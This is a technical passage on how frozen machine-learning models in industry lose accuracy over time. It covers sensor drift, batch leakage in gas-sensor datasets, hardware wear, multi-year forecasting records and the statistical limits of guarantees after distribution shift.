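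The setting also differs from a factory. Jourdan and colleagues describe the source as an industrial test rig and treat the recordings as similar to what a plant would produce, but Fonollosa and colleagues describe a small sealed chamber with computer-controlled flow, dry air at 10 percent humidity and a constant 5 volts on the heaters. These controls are useful for studying ageing because they remove much of the effect of weather. In a plant, the classifier would also have to handle humidity, vibration and mixtures of gases.

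### A year of baselines

Newer recordings show the behaviour of the sensors themselves more clearly. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) followed a commercial electronic nose with 62 sensors for 12 months. They made 700 recordings over 39 measuring days, each day measuring ethanol and two concentrations each of diacetyl and 2-phenylethanol, which matter in food and brewing. They used compressed air from a cylinder, kept its humidity between about 70 and 82 percent, and flushed the sensors for 24 hours beforehand.

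They then measured how much each sensor's baseline varied, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. Depending on the sensor, this was between 0.38 and 1.21 percent within a single day and between 26 and 41 percent over the whole year. These sensors use ultraviolet light to activate the film, in a chamber at about 40 °C, so the grain growth that affects films at several hundred degrees is unlikely to explain the variation over the year.

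A sensor's variation within a day had almost no correlation with its variation over the year (r = −0.08). A buyer who tested the array for one day would have learned very little about which sensors would stay steady over the year.

A 30 percent change in the baseline does not mean a 30 percent loss in accuracy. Wörner and colleagues also supply the *relative difference*, which is the change in resistance caused by the sample divided by the baseline. If ageing multiplies the resistance by 0.7 both with and without the sample, the relative difference stays the same. It changes only if the sample's effect grows or shrinks relative to the baseline, as it would after poisoning. Other researchers can use the recordings to test how well classifiers do with each kind of input.

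*Electronic Noses for Environmental Monitoring Applications* describes a case in which sensor drift affected the final estimate. Researchers measured benzene outdoors with errors of 2 to 6 percent at first, but the error grew as the sensors drifted.

### When the baseline gives away the gas

Ageing can also raise a test score, as Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found in *Drift in a popular metal oxide sensor dataset reveals limitations*. They examined a different dataset, published by Vergara and colleagues in 2013, which contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases made over 16 months with 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. The original description mentions a random order, but the times in the file names showed that the laboratory had recorded the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart. The baseline had drifted between batches, so a model could identify the gas from baseline differences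 that reflected the recording date.

Each recording begins 20 seconds before any gas is released. Dennler and colleagues used only the first tenth of a second of each recording, training a support vector machine on 80 percent of the recordings and testing it on the rest. It classified the gas correctly in 94.3 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing among the ten gases.

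They next subtracted each sensor's starting value, which is the usual correction. Accuracy at the start of a recording fell to the level of guessing, because every sensor now started at zero. Five seconds later, with still no gas present, accuracy was clearly above that level. The baseline also moved slightly within each recording, in a way that differed between batches. Slow recovery from earlier exposure to gas is one possible reason.

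Finally, they looked for the data that drift had affected least. They kept three gases recorded close together in time, left out the sensor that drifted most, and chose a more stable sensor board. After they subtracted the starting values, accuracy was near the 33 percent expected from guessing until the gas arrived, then rose to slightly above 60 percent. That is far below the near-perfect results on all ten gases, although three gases should be easier to distinguish. The chosen board was also to one side of the main gas stream, so 60 percent may underestimate what the sensors could do.

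Dennler and colleagues identified 18 publications that had used the recordings to test gas classifiers. None described subtracting the baseline, and at least one reported an accuracy of 100 percent. The reported accuracies probably overstate how well the classifiers recognise gases. They may also have harmed other work by making a valid result of 60 percent on cleaner data look poor.

As with the refinery records, splitting the data at random can hide drift. Here it even raised the score, because the classifier had learned to recognize each batch. Inspectors at a plant can create the same problem without noticing. If they photograph good parts in January and defective ones in March, a model trained on the photos can learn to recognize the extra dust on the lens instead of the defects.

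One simple check is to train the same kind of model on a section of the input that cannot contain the answer, such as the seconds before the gas arrives or a strip of the image beside the inspected part. A score well above guessing shows that the model can predict the answer from something other than the gas or the defect. Dennler and colleagues recommend preventing this by mixing the order of the gases, recording a reference gas at short intervals, and taking training and test data from different periods.

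The review discusses the warning by Dennler and colleagues in connection with the 36-month recordings, but the warning concerns the wind-tunnel recordings. For the 36-month set, Fonollosa and colleagues state that they injected the gases in random order. Outsiders cannot check this as closely as they can for the wind-tunnel set, because the public files group the runs into batches of one or more months and give no exact times. The newer recordings by Wörner and colleagues have exact times but use the same order of samples every day, which makes days comparable but links each substance to a time of day. Variation of about 1 percent within a day leaves a classifier much less to exploit than the wind-tunnel baselines did, but the link is a reason to repeat the check on these recordings.

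### Dirt, wear and replaced parts

Most of the changes described so far are gradual, but maintenance can change a component's inputs suddenly. Suppose dust on a camera lens darkens the image by 1 percent of its original brightness each week, and a cleaner wipes the lens every ten weeks. Brightness falls to 90 percent and then returns to 100 percent when the lens is wiped. A model trained on images with artificial changes in brightness may cope with both the gradual fall and the sudden rise. Dust rarely settles evenly, though, so it changes more than overall brightness. A scratch from the cleaning cloth would also appear at the same place in every later image, and a model could misclassify it as a defect. If the engineers had collected the training images just before a cleaning, images taken through a clean lens would differ more from the training data than images taken through a dusty one.

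Jourdan and colleagues list tool and machine wear among the sources of change in manufacturing, along with sensor failure, drift and recalibration. A worn cutting tool may leave a rougher surface that the customer would still accept but the inspection model classifies as defective. Fault-prediction models often have to detect wear, but wear in a neighbouring gearbox can raise the background vibration and hide the signal. Replacing a part also removes the old part's individual characteristics, and the bearing experiments described earlier suggest that this can matter more than a change of load.

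Recalibrating a sensor ought to help a frozen model, and in the simplest case it does. If a technician corrects the column's thermometer after 12 months, its readings jump by 1.2 degrees and the error of 0.24 points disappears. Now suppose that software had been adjusting the constant term a₀ to match the laboratory samples, and had raised it from 1.00 to 1.24 by then. With the corrected thermometer, a mixture with 1.80 percent impurity is at 94.0 °C, and the estimate is

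1.24 + 0.20 × (94.0 − 90) = 2.04 percent

After a technician repairs the sensor, the same error is corrected twice, once by the repair and once by a₀, and the plant would reject good product as a result. The correction in a₀ remains until someone resets it or the software reduces it over the following samples.

### Wear in the computer

Computing hardware also ages. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (Lanzieri, Martino and colleagues, 2024) surveys wear in the small computers built into machines. Heat and electric fields gradually leave unwanted charges in the thin insulating layer that helps control a transistor, so the transistor needs a higher voltage to switch and switches more slowly. Some of this damage can recover when the voltage is off, but damage from high-energy electrons does not. Capacitors in power supplies slowly lose their liquid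 filling, which makes them run hotter and lose it faster.

The metal connections inside a chip wear out as the current pushes their atoms along. Lanzieri and colleagues give the usual formula for the median time to failure:

MTF = A × J⁻² × exp(φ / kT)

J is the current per unit of cross-sectional area, T is the absolute temperature, k is the Boltzmann constant, and A and φ depend on the material. Doubling J cuts the median life to a quarter. Raising a chip's temperature from 60 to 80 °C has the same effect if φ is 0.7 electronvolts, a value assumed here for illustration. A hot cabinet beside a furnace can therefore speed up a chip's ageing as well as affect that day's readings.

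In an ordinary digital computer, this wear has quite different effects from sensor drift. A slower transistor gives exactly the same result as a new one as long as the circuits finish each step in time. Once they are too slow, or a memory cell fails, the result can be late, missing or badly wrong. For example, a single error that reversed the sign of the column's slope, from 0.20 to −0.20, would change the estimate at 95 °C from 2.0 to 0.0 percent. An operator might well notice that, but would be less likely to notice an error in the last digits of a parameter, which would also do less harm.

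Analogue memory chips are an exception. They are much less common than digital ones, but they can run neural networks with little energy. They store each parameter as a *conductance*, the ease with which current passes through a memory cell. The input arrives as a voltage, the current is voltage times conductance, and the currents from many cells add up to the weighted sum that the model needs. In some of these memories the conductance slowly falls after programming, roughly as

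G(t) = G(t₀) × (t / t₀)^(−ν)

With an assumed ν of 0.05, a cell keeps 74 percent of its first-day conductance after a year. If the column's slope were stored in such a cell, it would shrink from 0.20 to about 0.15. With the constant 1.0 stored digitally, the estimate at 95 °C would then be 1.74 percent instead of 2.0 percent. The parameters of a model on such a chip change without retraining, so the model is not strictly frozen. How much they change depends on the memory material and on any correction built into the chip, so these figures only illustrate how the error arises.

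The wear of transistors and metal connections is well documented, but how a machine should respond to it is less certain. In the July 2026 comment *Machines that know they are aging*, Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar propose that autonomous systems keep running health scores between 0 and 1 for their power supply, sensors, memory and processor. As the scores fall, the system would switch to simpler models, plan less far ahead and drop less important tasks. They support this with simulations of a marine vehicle, in which a system that did not account for its own ageing performed well early in a long mission and then deteriorated. They report no measurements from deployed systems.

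The proposal suits satellites and underwater vehicles better than plants, where a technician can replace a worn part. It also leaves unsolved the hardest step for a plant, which is estimating how far a thermometer has drifted in order to lower its health score by the right amount. The estimate would come from physical models of wear, but Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of these models varies with the conditions of use. They also warn that a system that changes its own behaviour might make decisions its designers never authorized, and they call for explicit rules and human oversight of each change of mode.

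## How a model's error grows with the time since training

Engineers can measure ageing without knowing which part of the system has aged. They freeze a model, keep comparing its outputs with reference measurements, and plot its error against its age. They count the model's age from the time of its training data, not from its installation. *Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (2026) describes models trained from simulations of live conditions, where the underlying data are on average at least 134.8 minutes old when the model goes into use.

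### Twenty thousand simulated deployments

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "AI aging" for a model's loss of accuracy as the time since training grows. Its 32 datasets cover departure delays at 15 US airports, closing prices of 11 shares, examination delays at four outpatient facilities of one hospital, and next-day temperature and humidity in Basel.

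Vela and colleagues tried four types of model on each dataset: a linear model, a random forest, a neural network and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. This gave 128 pairs of model type and dataset. They kept only models that did well at first, explaining 70 to 90 percent of the variation in the predicted quantity, and only datasets in which that quantity never changed abruptly.

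They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each simulation picked a date t₀ at random, trained a model on the year of data ending at t₀, and tested it on data from dT days later, where dT was also random. The result was a ratio of two mean squared errors (MSE):

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 1 means the model is as accurate as it was at training time. At a ratio of 2, its typical error is about 41 percent larger, because the MSE averages squared errors. For each pair, Vela and colleagues plotted the ratios against age and drew curves for the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles.

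They found degradation in 91 percent of the pairs. In some, the error grew gradually, at most in proportion to age, and occasionally fell temporarily. In others, the error changed abruptly. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose steeply, while a linear model trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate throughout.

In a third group of models, the median error changed little, but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles widened or fluctuated. A plant that tracked only the median would miss that such a model's worst errors were growing.

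In the last common pattern, errors rose and fell with a period of 365 days, even for an airport and a hospital facility whose delays showed no visible yearly cycle. On the weather data, the errors of a neural network trained on three months had a stronger yearly cycle and higher peaks than those of the same network trained on a full year. The invented column's estimator has the same weakness because it was trained only on summer data.

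### What the 91 percent leaves out

Vela and colleagues do not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation, so the 91 percent could include many models that got only slightly worse. The figure also depends heavily on two fields, since airports and shares supply 26 of the 32 datasets. None of the data comes from an industrial plant.

The ratio also reflects how hard the dates are to predict, not just the model's age. Suppose a model never ages but has an MSE of 1 every summer and 4 every winter. Six months after training, its ratio is 4 if it was trained in summer and 0.25 if it was trained in winter. After 12 months, the ratio is 1 in both cases. The percentile curves would move apart and come together again every year, and some of the seasonal and widening patterns may have arisen this way.

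A fairer comparison tests an old model and a fresh one on the same data. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which deals with medical prediction, defines the effect of ageing by Δ years as the average, over the available test years t, of

(AUC_t − AUC_{t−Δ}) / (AUC_t − 0.5)

AUC is the AUROC used earlier, so a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AUC_t is the score of a model trained for year t, and AUC_{t−Δ} is the score, also on year t, of a model trained Δ years earlier. If the fresh model scores 0.85 and the old one 0.78, the old model has lost 0.07 of the fresh model's 0.35 advantage over guessing, or 20 percent. A hard year lowers both scores, so it distorts this percentage much less than it distorts either score alone.

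*Drift Happens* (2026) uses a simpler method, averaging the accuracy at each age over all training dates. This reduces the influence of any one hard period, but it helps least at the greatest ages, because only the earliest training dates are followed by enough test data to reach those ages.

### Is ageing something other than drift?

Vela and colleagues go further and argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift in the data can trigger but not entirely explain. For a frozen model that always gives the same output for the same input, this cannot be right. Write f for the model, L for the loss, and P_t(x,y) for the frequency of each pair of input and correct output at time t. The expected error is

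R(t) = Σ P_t(x,y) × L(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Neither f nor L depends on time. If P_t stays the same, so does R(t), however old the model is. The error in a particular test can still vary by chance, because each test uses a limited number of cases, but a lasting rise requires a change in P(X,Y), which is drift as defined at the start.

They argue that two models can age very differently on the same data. Drift alone can produce that difference. Suppose the invented column's training temperatures ran from 88 to 96 °C, and the engineers fitted both the straight line and a random forest. A forest averages values from its training data, so above 96 °C its estimate stays near 2.2 percent. If the column later runs at 98 °C and the true relation is still the straight line, the line correctly gives 2.6 percent, while the forest's estimate is 0.4 points too low.

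Their other argument is that random training dates minimize the influence of drift. Random dates do even out one-off events. A steady drift, however, produces the same mismatch at a given age whatever the starting date. Take the column's thermometer, whose drift lowers the estimate by another 0.02 percentage points each month, and assume that random errors alone give an MSE of 0.01 just after training. With dT in months,

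E_rel(dT) = [0.01 + (0.02 × dT)²] / 0.01 = 1 + 0.04 × dT²

The ratio is 1.04 after one month, 2 after five months and 6.76 after a year. A model retrained in any month would start the same curve again from that month, because retraining would correct for the offset built up by then.

The formula also shows that the ratio can grow faster and faster even when the sensor drifts at a constant rate. Vela and colleagues' gradual pattern includes only linear or slower growth, so it would exclude this thermometer. The sharpest breaks they found are more likely to come from inputs that leave the range of a model's training data than from squaring, which probably does not explain them.

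Vela and colleagues chose datasets that looked steady, but many models still failed on them, and neither the plots nor the visible trends showed which model would fail or when. Plots of each input and of the output can look normal while the relation between inputs and output changes. With dozens of inputs, nobody can inspect the full joint distribution of inputs and output, P(X,Y).

### Four years in a heating network

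One of the few industrial records of frozen models over several years comes from a district heating network in Munich. By the end of the measurements, the network supplied 11 buildings, including hotels and offices, from one energy centre. In *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting*, Spoek, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) trained eight types of forecasting model on data from 2020 and tested them on the next four years. They also tested versions retrained on the preceding year of data after every alarm from a *drift detector*, a statistical procedure that signals when new data no longer resemble earlier data.

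The table gives the average error of the eight types as a percentage of the mean heat load. The last two columns describe the heat loads. The distance measures how much each year's distribution of loads differs from the previous year's, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Year | Frozen since 2020 | Retrained | Relative reduction | Distance from previous year | Drift alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
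| 2021 | 19.96 | 19.09 | 4.4% | 0.39 | 65 |
| 2022 | 19.55 | 17.62 | 9.9% | 0.16 | 26 |
| 2023 | 22.85 | 19.67 | 13.9% | 0.18 | 27 |
| 2024 | 20.69 | 16.89 | 18.4% | 0.16 | 31 |

The effect of ageing is clearer when the frozen models are compared with the retrained ones. The frozen models' error was less than one point higher in 2024 than in 2021, while the retrained models improved by more than two points. By 2024, a plant that had kept its 2020 models had almost a fifth less accuracy than retraining would have given it, and the gap had widened every year. The error in kilowatts grew more than the percentages suggest, because the network was expanding and the same percentage of a larger load is more heat.

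The data summaries would have been a poor guide to these results. 2022 and 2023 look almost the same by both measures, but the frozen models had their lowest error in one of those years and their highest in the other, although the uncertainty ranges of the two errors overlap. Retraining helped least in 2021, the year the loads changed most, possibly in part because a model retrained early in 2021 still learned mostly from 2020 data.

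The effect of retraining varied widely between model types, which the averages don't show. Over the four years, retraining cut the error of one gradient-boosting model from 30.03 to 19.31 percent, while two of the neural-network types got worse. Growing demand may explain the improvement, since models built from decision trees, such as this one, have trouble predicting loads higher than any in their training data.

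The Munich figures come from models trained on a single year, 2020, so the effect of age cannot be separated from the effect of that year's unusual conditions. It was the first year of the pandemic, and many hotels and offices stood empty. The frozen models also received recent heat loads as inputs, so they could follow some of the changes without being retrained. A soft sensor that never receives laboratory measurements of the quantity it estimates cannot adjust in this way.

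### Wafers, catalysts and shorter records

Chip factories measure only some of their silicon wafers and estimate the rest with soft sensors, which the industry calls *virtual metrology*. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on two sets of wafers from an etching process. They ordered the wafers by time, trained on the first 25 percent, chose settings on the next 5 percent, and tested on the next 10 percent and then on the final 60 percent.

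On the first set, with 899 wafers, the typical error of a frozen linear model rose from 0.171 on the earlier test wafers to 1.297 on the later ones. On the second, with 5,798 wafers, it rose from 1.092 to 1.138. The squared error therefore grew by a factor of about 57 on the first set and 1.09 on the second, but both would count equally in a simple tally of models that got worse.

The type of model made almost no difference on the first set. Four frozen models, from the linear one to a large neural network, all ended with errors between 1.29 and 1.33 after an abrupt change in the process. The added error was mostly an offset between predictions and measurements. Choi and colleagues also built a model that corrected itself after every measured wafer, and its error on the later wafers was 0.210. Without the part that tracked the offset, the error was 1.233. A plant with such a record could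 suspect a change in equipment or calibration before doubting the whole fitted relation.

*Forecasting Industrial Aging Processes with Machine Learning Methods* (Bogojeski, Sauer and colleagues, 2020) uses seven years of data from a BASF chemical plant to predict how carbon deposits would clog a reactor. The deposits raise the pressure drop across the catalyst until operators burn them off, which they do every 4 to 7 days. The plant replaces the whole catalyst every 6 to 24 months. Bogojeski and colleagues trained on the first two of the three catalyst fillings in the data and tested on the third.

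The squared error is scaled so that always guessing the average would score roughly 1. A linear model's error rose from 0.467 on its training data to 0.483 on the new catalyst. The error of kernel ridge regression, a more flexible model that predicts from how similar a case is to its training examples, rose from 0.206 to 1.160. It was much more accurate than the linear model on the training data, but on the new catalyst it did worse than always guessing the average.

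Ageing may not be the whole cause, because a flexible model can fit the noise in its training data and then do badly on any new case, even one from the same week. Testing the model on cycles from the first two fillings that were left out of training would have shown how much of the increase came with the third.

Other records suggest that models age at very different speeds:

- *Prediction of GPU Failures Under Deep Learning Workloads* (2022) reports that, in a test covering one April, predictions of chip failures were about as precise with retraining every three days as with daily retraining, but significantly less precise at intervals of five days or more.
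- *PowerNet* (2019) reports that a model of electricity demand kept an average error of around 11 percent for more than three weeks.
- The short-lived models described at the start of this section lose accuracy within hours. For one type, versions trained on 6 or 24 hours of history were best for the first six hours, and a version trained on 48 hours was best after that.

Forecast error can change differently over time even on similar machines. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracks forecasts of processor and memory use for 16 data series. The error rose gradually for some machines, while for others it rose for only a week or two and then recovered. An average curve over the whole fleet would describe neither group well.

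Few long records track the yearly error of one frozen model on real equipment, and some of the longest use different measures. *A Statistical Framework for District Energy Long-term Electric Load Forecasting* (2025) forecasts a campus's electricity demand over 11 years from a single year of training data. In one six-year test, the forecast total was 100.2 percent of the measured total. That is impressive for planning, but overestimates in some years can cancel underestimates in others, so the total is weak evidence of how the error grew. Trade secrecy also limits what is published. Choi and colleagues could not release the original sensor signals, and they report the age of their models as a share of wafers processed, not in calendar time.

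Maintenance can distort long records where they exist. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025) used learned models to measure how the performance of Vestas wind turbines changed each year. When the models used the full set of inputs, most of the results suggested that the turbines were improving with age. The paper attributes this to periodic recalibration of the turbines' data-recording system. For one turbine, the relation between a blade-load signal and the power output changed from 2021 onwards, while the relations for two similar signals did not. Comparing a turbine's data with a frozen model's predictions cannot by itself show whether the turbine improved or a sensor was recalibrated.

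### When using a component changes its data

All the measurements so far leave out the effects of acting on the model's output. In a plant, people and controllers act on that output, and *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* lists control, alarms and production scheduling among the things that biased estimates can affect before new samples and retraining correct the estimates.

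In the invented column, a controller that holds the estimate at 2.0 percent hides the thermometer's drift. Whenever the drift lowers the estimate, the controller sends less condensed liquid back down the column, and the column warms until the estimate returns to 2.0 percent.

Because of the controller, a change that would have been visible in the inputs becomes a pure relation shift, in which the same reading now goes with a dirtier product. The change would still show in the laboratory samples and in the flow of returned liquid, which has been falling all year. The flow alone would not be enough to confirm it, since a change in the feed could also lower the flow.

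Acting on a fault-prediction model's alarms can similarly make its accuracy hard to measure. Suppose a model flags 20 bearings in a year, 18 of which would have failed, and the maintenance crew replaces them all. The records then contain 20 alarms and no breakdowns, so the model appears to have been wrong every time unless someone inspects the removed bearings.

Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. Bogojeski and colleagues describe a catalyst that gradually loses activity, so the reactor converts less of its raw material. Operators raise the temperature to keep the conversion rate at a set point. The temperature then depends partly on the conversion rate, which the model is supposed to predict. Bogojeski and colleagues warn about this effect but did not measure it.

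Testing a forecast on old records can understate its error. A forecast made on Monday for Friday needs Friday's temperature as an input. The records already contain that temperature, including the increases that operators made during the week because the catalyst was decaying, so the model can use it to infer the decay. On a real Monday, nobody knows yet how far the operators will have to raise the temperature, so the model lacks this information and its error is larger.

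A change in operating practice can remove the clue as well. Suppose operators normally raise the temperature from 300 to 320 °C over a catalyst's life, and a model has learned to estimate the catalyst's condition from the temperature. If they decide one year to stop at 310 °C to save fuel, the model's estimate will stay at half-worn while the catalyst keeps decaying. The model, the sensors and the chemistry haven't changed, but the new practice has changed the relation between temperature and catalyst condition that the model learned.

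A software agent that combines a language model with a memory of earlier sessions can also age, even when the model's parameters are frozen. The memory grows, and some systems repeatedly summarize it, so the agent's answer to the same question can change even if the correct answer has not. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a test for such agents, and reports about 400 trials of 50 to 200 sessions with ten memory systems and six models. It distinguishes four causes of decline: summaries that drop details, similar entries that crowd out the right one, outdated facts that stay in use, and maintenance such as replacing the model. One simple system kept every stored fact, yet between sessions 8 and 50 its accuracy on those facts fell by 37 percentage points as similar entries accumulated.

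## Why guarantees are harder than for conventional software

Engineers can use records like those of the Munich heating network to see how much a model's error has grown so far. A guarantee must also cover next year, so engineers need a reason to expect the component to keep working. They have good reasons for hand-written programs and physical parts, but weaker ones for learned components.

### Programs, physical parts and learned components

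Engineers check a hand-written program against a *specification*, a statement of what the program must do in each situation. It might require an alarm to sound within one second whenever a tank is more than 90 percent full. A tester can try levels just below and just above 90 percent, and a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the level with that limit. Code does not wear out, so a program that meets its specification today will still meet it next year on the same computer. If it fails, the cause is usually a design mistake that an unusual combination of events has exposed.

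Physical parts often wear predictably. By the standard formula for ball bearings, service life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, so a bearing under half the load lasts about eight times as long. A plant can use the formula to choose a replacement interval. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that mechanical engineers can to some degree design a part for a chosen reliability, whereas software designers have very little ability to do so. Parts tend to fail from too much of an identifiable stress, such as load or heat, so a part that survives a test at high stress should survive normal use. Software has no comparable scale of stress.

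Learned components have neither a full specification nor a general law of wear. Engineers train a model to inspect surfaces, for example, because they cannot state what an intact surface looks like in every kind of light. The choice of training data takes the place of a specification, according to ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the ISO/IEC text unchanged. A reviewer therefore has no individual requirements to trace through the model. Engineers also cannot test one safety measure at a time. If they add images of glare to the training data to prevent false alarms in low sun, the new training may also change how the model treats scratches.

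In the wafer records, the same type of linear model aged badly on one set of wafers and hardly at all on the other, so no catalogue could give a replacement interval for a model.

| | Hand-written program | Physical part | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers check it against | Specification | Drawings and load ratings | Held-back examples |
| Usual cause of later failure | Old design mistake, or a changed environment | Wear | Change in the plant, sensors or raw material |
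| Reason to expect it to keep working | Code does not wear, and its designers can list their assumptions | Known laws of wear, with a safety margin | Evidence that conditions still resemble those of the test |

### Conventional software also ages

Ordinary programs also fail when the world around them changes, so an engineer could object that the table is unfair. In *Software Aging*, a 1994 talk, Parnas agreed that mathematics does not decay and that a program that is correct today will be correct in 100 years, but he called this not really relevant. His first program, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly if he could find the right computer, but nobody would want to use it.

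Parnas attributed software ageing to two causes: owners fail to adapt a program to changing needs, or people who do not understand its original design damage its structure when they change it. A frozen model has the first problem because it stays the same while the plant changes. Retraining can cause a version of the second because the new model may lose abilities that the old one had.

Conventional control systems also depend on their environment. Bulusu describes a controller that is provably stable at an assumed sampling rate, a proof that may no longer hold if another task on the same computer delays its readings. Mechanical wear can also invalidate the simplified equations engineers used to design a controller.

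A failed assumption is easier to find in conventional software than in a machine-learning component. A conventional controller's sampling rate, for example, is written in its design documents, and a technician can measure it. Engineers can check separately whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification still suits the plant. For the second question, they have a list of assumptions to check, though it may be incomplete.

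In the invented column, the estimator depends on pressure, although pressure does not appear in its formula. A chemical engineer who derived the formula from boiling points would have needed a value for the pressure and would probably have written it down. Fitting the same formula to summer data does not require that value. Anyone who relies on a fitted model assumes that new data will resemble the training data in every respect that affects the correct answer, but nobody has to list those respects to train the model.

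This is a difference of degree. An old, undocumented program can be as hard to judge as a neural network, and a straight-line model with one input is easier to examine than most programs. Littlewood and Strigini also observed that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the result to predict its reliability in another.

### What a test set proves

Tests on held-back examples do support a guarantee, but a limited one. Write p for the component's true error rate under the test conditions and p̂ for the share of errors in n test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability that the two differ by ε or more:

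P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. With a margin ε of 1 percentage point, this gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002 ≈ 18,400

The result holds for any type of model and any error rate. Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. If engineers already know that the error rate is near 5 percent, they can use a less cautious calculation that requires only about 1,800 cases. A camera on a fast production line can photograph 18,400 parts in a day or two, although inspectors still have to label them. The invented column, with three laboratory samples a day, would take almost 17 years to produce 18,400 cases.

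The inequality also depends on three conditions. The engineers must not have used the test cases to fit or choose the model. The cases must be independent, so 1,000 photographs of one casting do not count as 1,000 cases, and consecutive laboratory samples from a column are not independent if they share the same feed and weather. The cases must also come from the distribution that the guarantee is meant to cover.

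The hypothetical inspection camera had an error rate of 1.45 percent in its test and 4.6 percent in the month with more low sun. A test with 18,400 images that measured exactly 1.45 percent would put the true rate between 0.45 and 2.45 percent. The inequality would still hold for the mix of light in the test, but the camera no longer received that mix. More images from the old mix would only narrow the interval around 1.45 percent.

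Testing each lighting condition separately would protect the plant against a new mix of the listed conditions, but not against an unlisted condition. Testing ten conditions would take about 184,000 images, and somewhat more if all ten intervals had to hold at once.

### What theory can promise after a shift

A theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues from 2010 limits how much worse a classifier can do when conditions change. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates it for yes-or-no decisions. In words,

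new error ≤ old error + distance between inputs + disagreement between correct answers

The old error is the classifier's error rate under the original conditions. To measure the distance, engineers divide the inputs into ranges and add up the differences between how often each range occurs under the old and new conditions. The disagreement is how often the same input has one correct answer under the old conditions and another under the new ones. Engineers can average it over the old or the new inputs and use the smaller result.

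The proof has two steps. First, a classifier that is wrong about a new case either disagrees with the old correct answer or agrees with it when the new correct answer is different, so the error rate on new cases is at most the classifier's rate of disagreement with the old answers plus the rate at which the old and new answers disagree. Second, averaging over the old inputs instead of the new ones changes a disagreement rate by at most the distance between the two input distributions.

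In the invented column, the product exceeds the 2.0 percent limit above 95.0 °C in summer and, because the pressure is lower, above 94.5 °C in winter. The frozen estimator always uses 95.0 °C as the threshold.

| Temperature | Share of summer readings | Share of winter readings | Correct answer in summer | Correct answer in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 94.5 °C | 85% | 84% | Within limit | Within limit |
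| 94.5 to 95.0 °C | 5% | 6% | Within limit | Over limit |
| Above 95.0 °C | 10% | 10% | Over limit | Over limit |

Suppose the estimator made no mistakes in summer, so the old error is 0, and readings are spread the same way within each range in both seasons. The distance between inputs is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 percentage points. The answers disagree for 5 percent of summer readings and 6 percent of winter readings, and the theorem uses the smaller figure, 5. The winter error can therefore be at most 0 + 2 + 5 = 7 percent, and the true error is 6 percent.

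An engineer can calculate the old error from summer laboratory samples and the distance from the thermometer's records. Together they come to 2 percent, well below the true winter error. The missing part is the disagreement, which the engineer cannot estimate without winter laboratory samples to give the correct outputs. With a sound physical reason to assume that the relation had not changed, the engineer could take the disagreement to be zero, and the theorem would be much more useful.

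Other versions of the theorem have the same gap. *On generalization in moment-based domain adaptation* (2020) gives a version whose last term is the smallest total error, across old and new conditions, that any single rule of the chosen type could achieve. This term is large when no single rule suits both conditions, and calculating it also requires correct outputs for the new conditions. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) warns about methods that transform old and new inputs until they look alike. Such a method may match intact parts in the old images with defective parts in the new ones. The two measurable terms would then be small even though the classifier got the new parts wrong.

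Even an unchanged relation does not make the problem easy. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a theorem by Ben-David and Urner for cases in which the old and new inputs are already close. To succeed in all such cases, a method needs at least

√[(λ + 1)^d × (1 − 2(ε + δ))]

samples in total from the old and new conditions. Here d is the number of inputs, λ limits how quickly the correct answer can change between nearby inputs, ε is the error allowed and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 40 inputs, λ = 1 and ε + δ = 0.1, the minimum is about 940,000 samples. This is a worst case, and a real plant with smooth, well-understood behaviour may need far fewer. To claim that, however, engineers need knowledge of the plant as well as data.

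### Two plants with the same temperature record

A constructed example proves that no procedure can detect every relation shift from the inputs alone. Take two copies of the invented column. Plant A runs at the summer pressure. Plant B runs at a lower pressure, so every mixture boils 0.5 degrees lower. For a whole year, the thermometers in both plants record exactly the same temperatures. The true impurities are

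Plant A: 1.0 + 0.20 × (T − 90)

Plant B: 1.1 + 0.20 × (T − 90)

At 94.8 °C, the product contains 1.96 percent impurity in plant A and 2.06 percent in plant B. The estimator gives 1.96 percent for both, so in plant B it passes product that is over the limit.

Any procedure that examines only the temperature record, however sophisticated, receives the same data from both plants. If the procedure does not involve chance, it gives the same answer for both, so if it raises no alarm in plant A, where the estimator is right, it raises none in plant B, where the estimator is wrong. If it does involve chance, its probability of raising an alarm is the same in both plants. A procedure that raises a false alarm in plant A 5 percent of the time therefore detects the error in plant B only 5 percent of the time.

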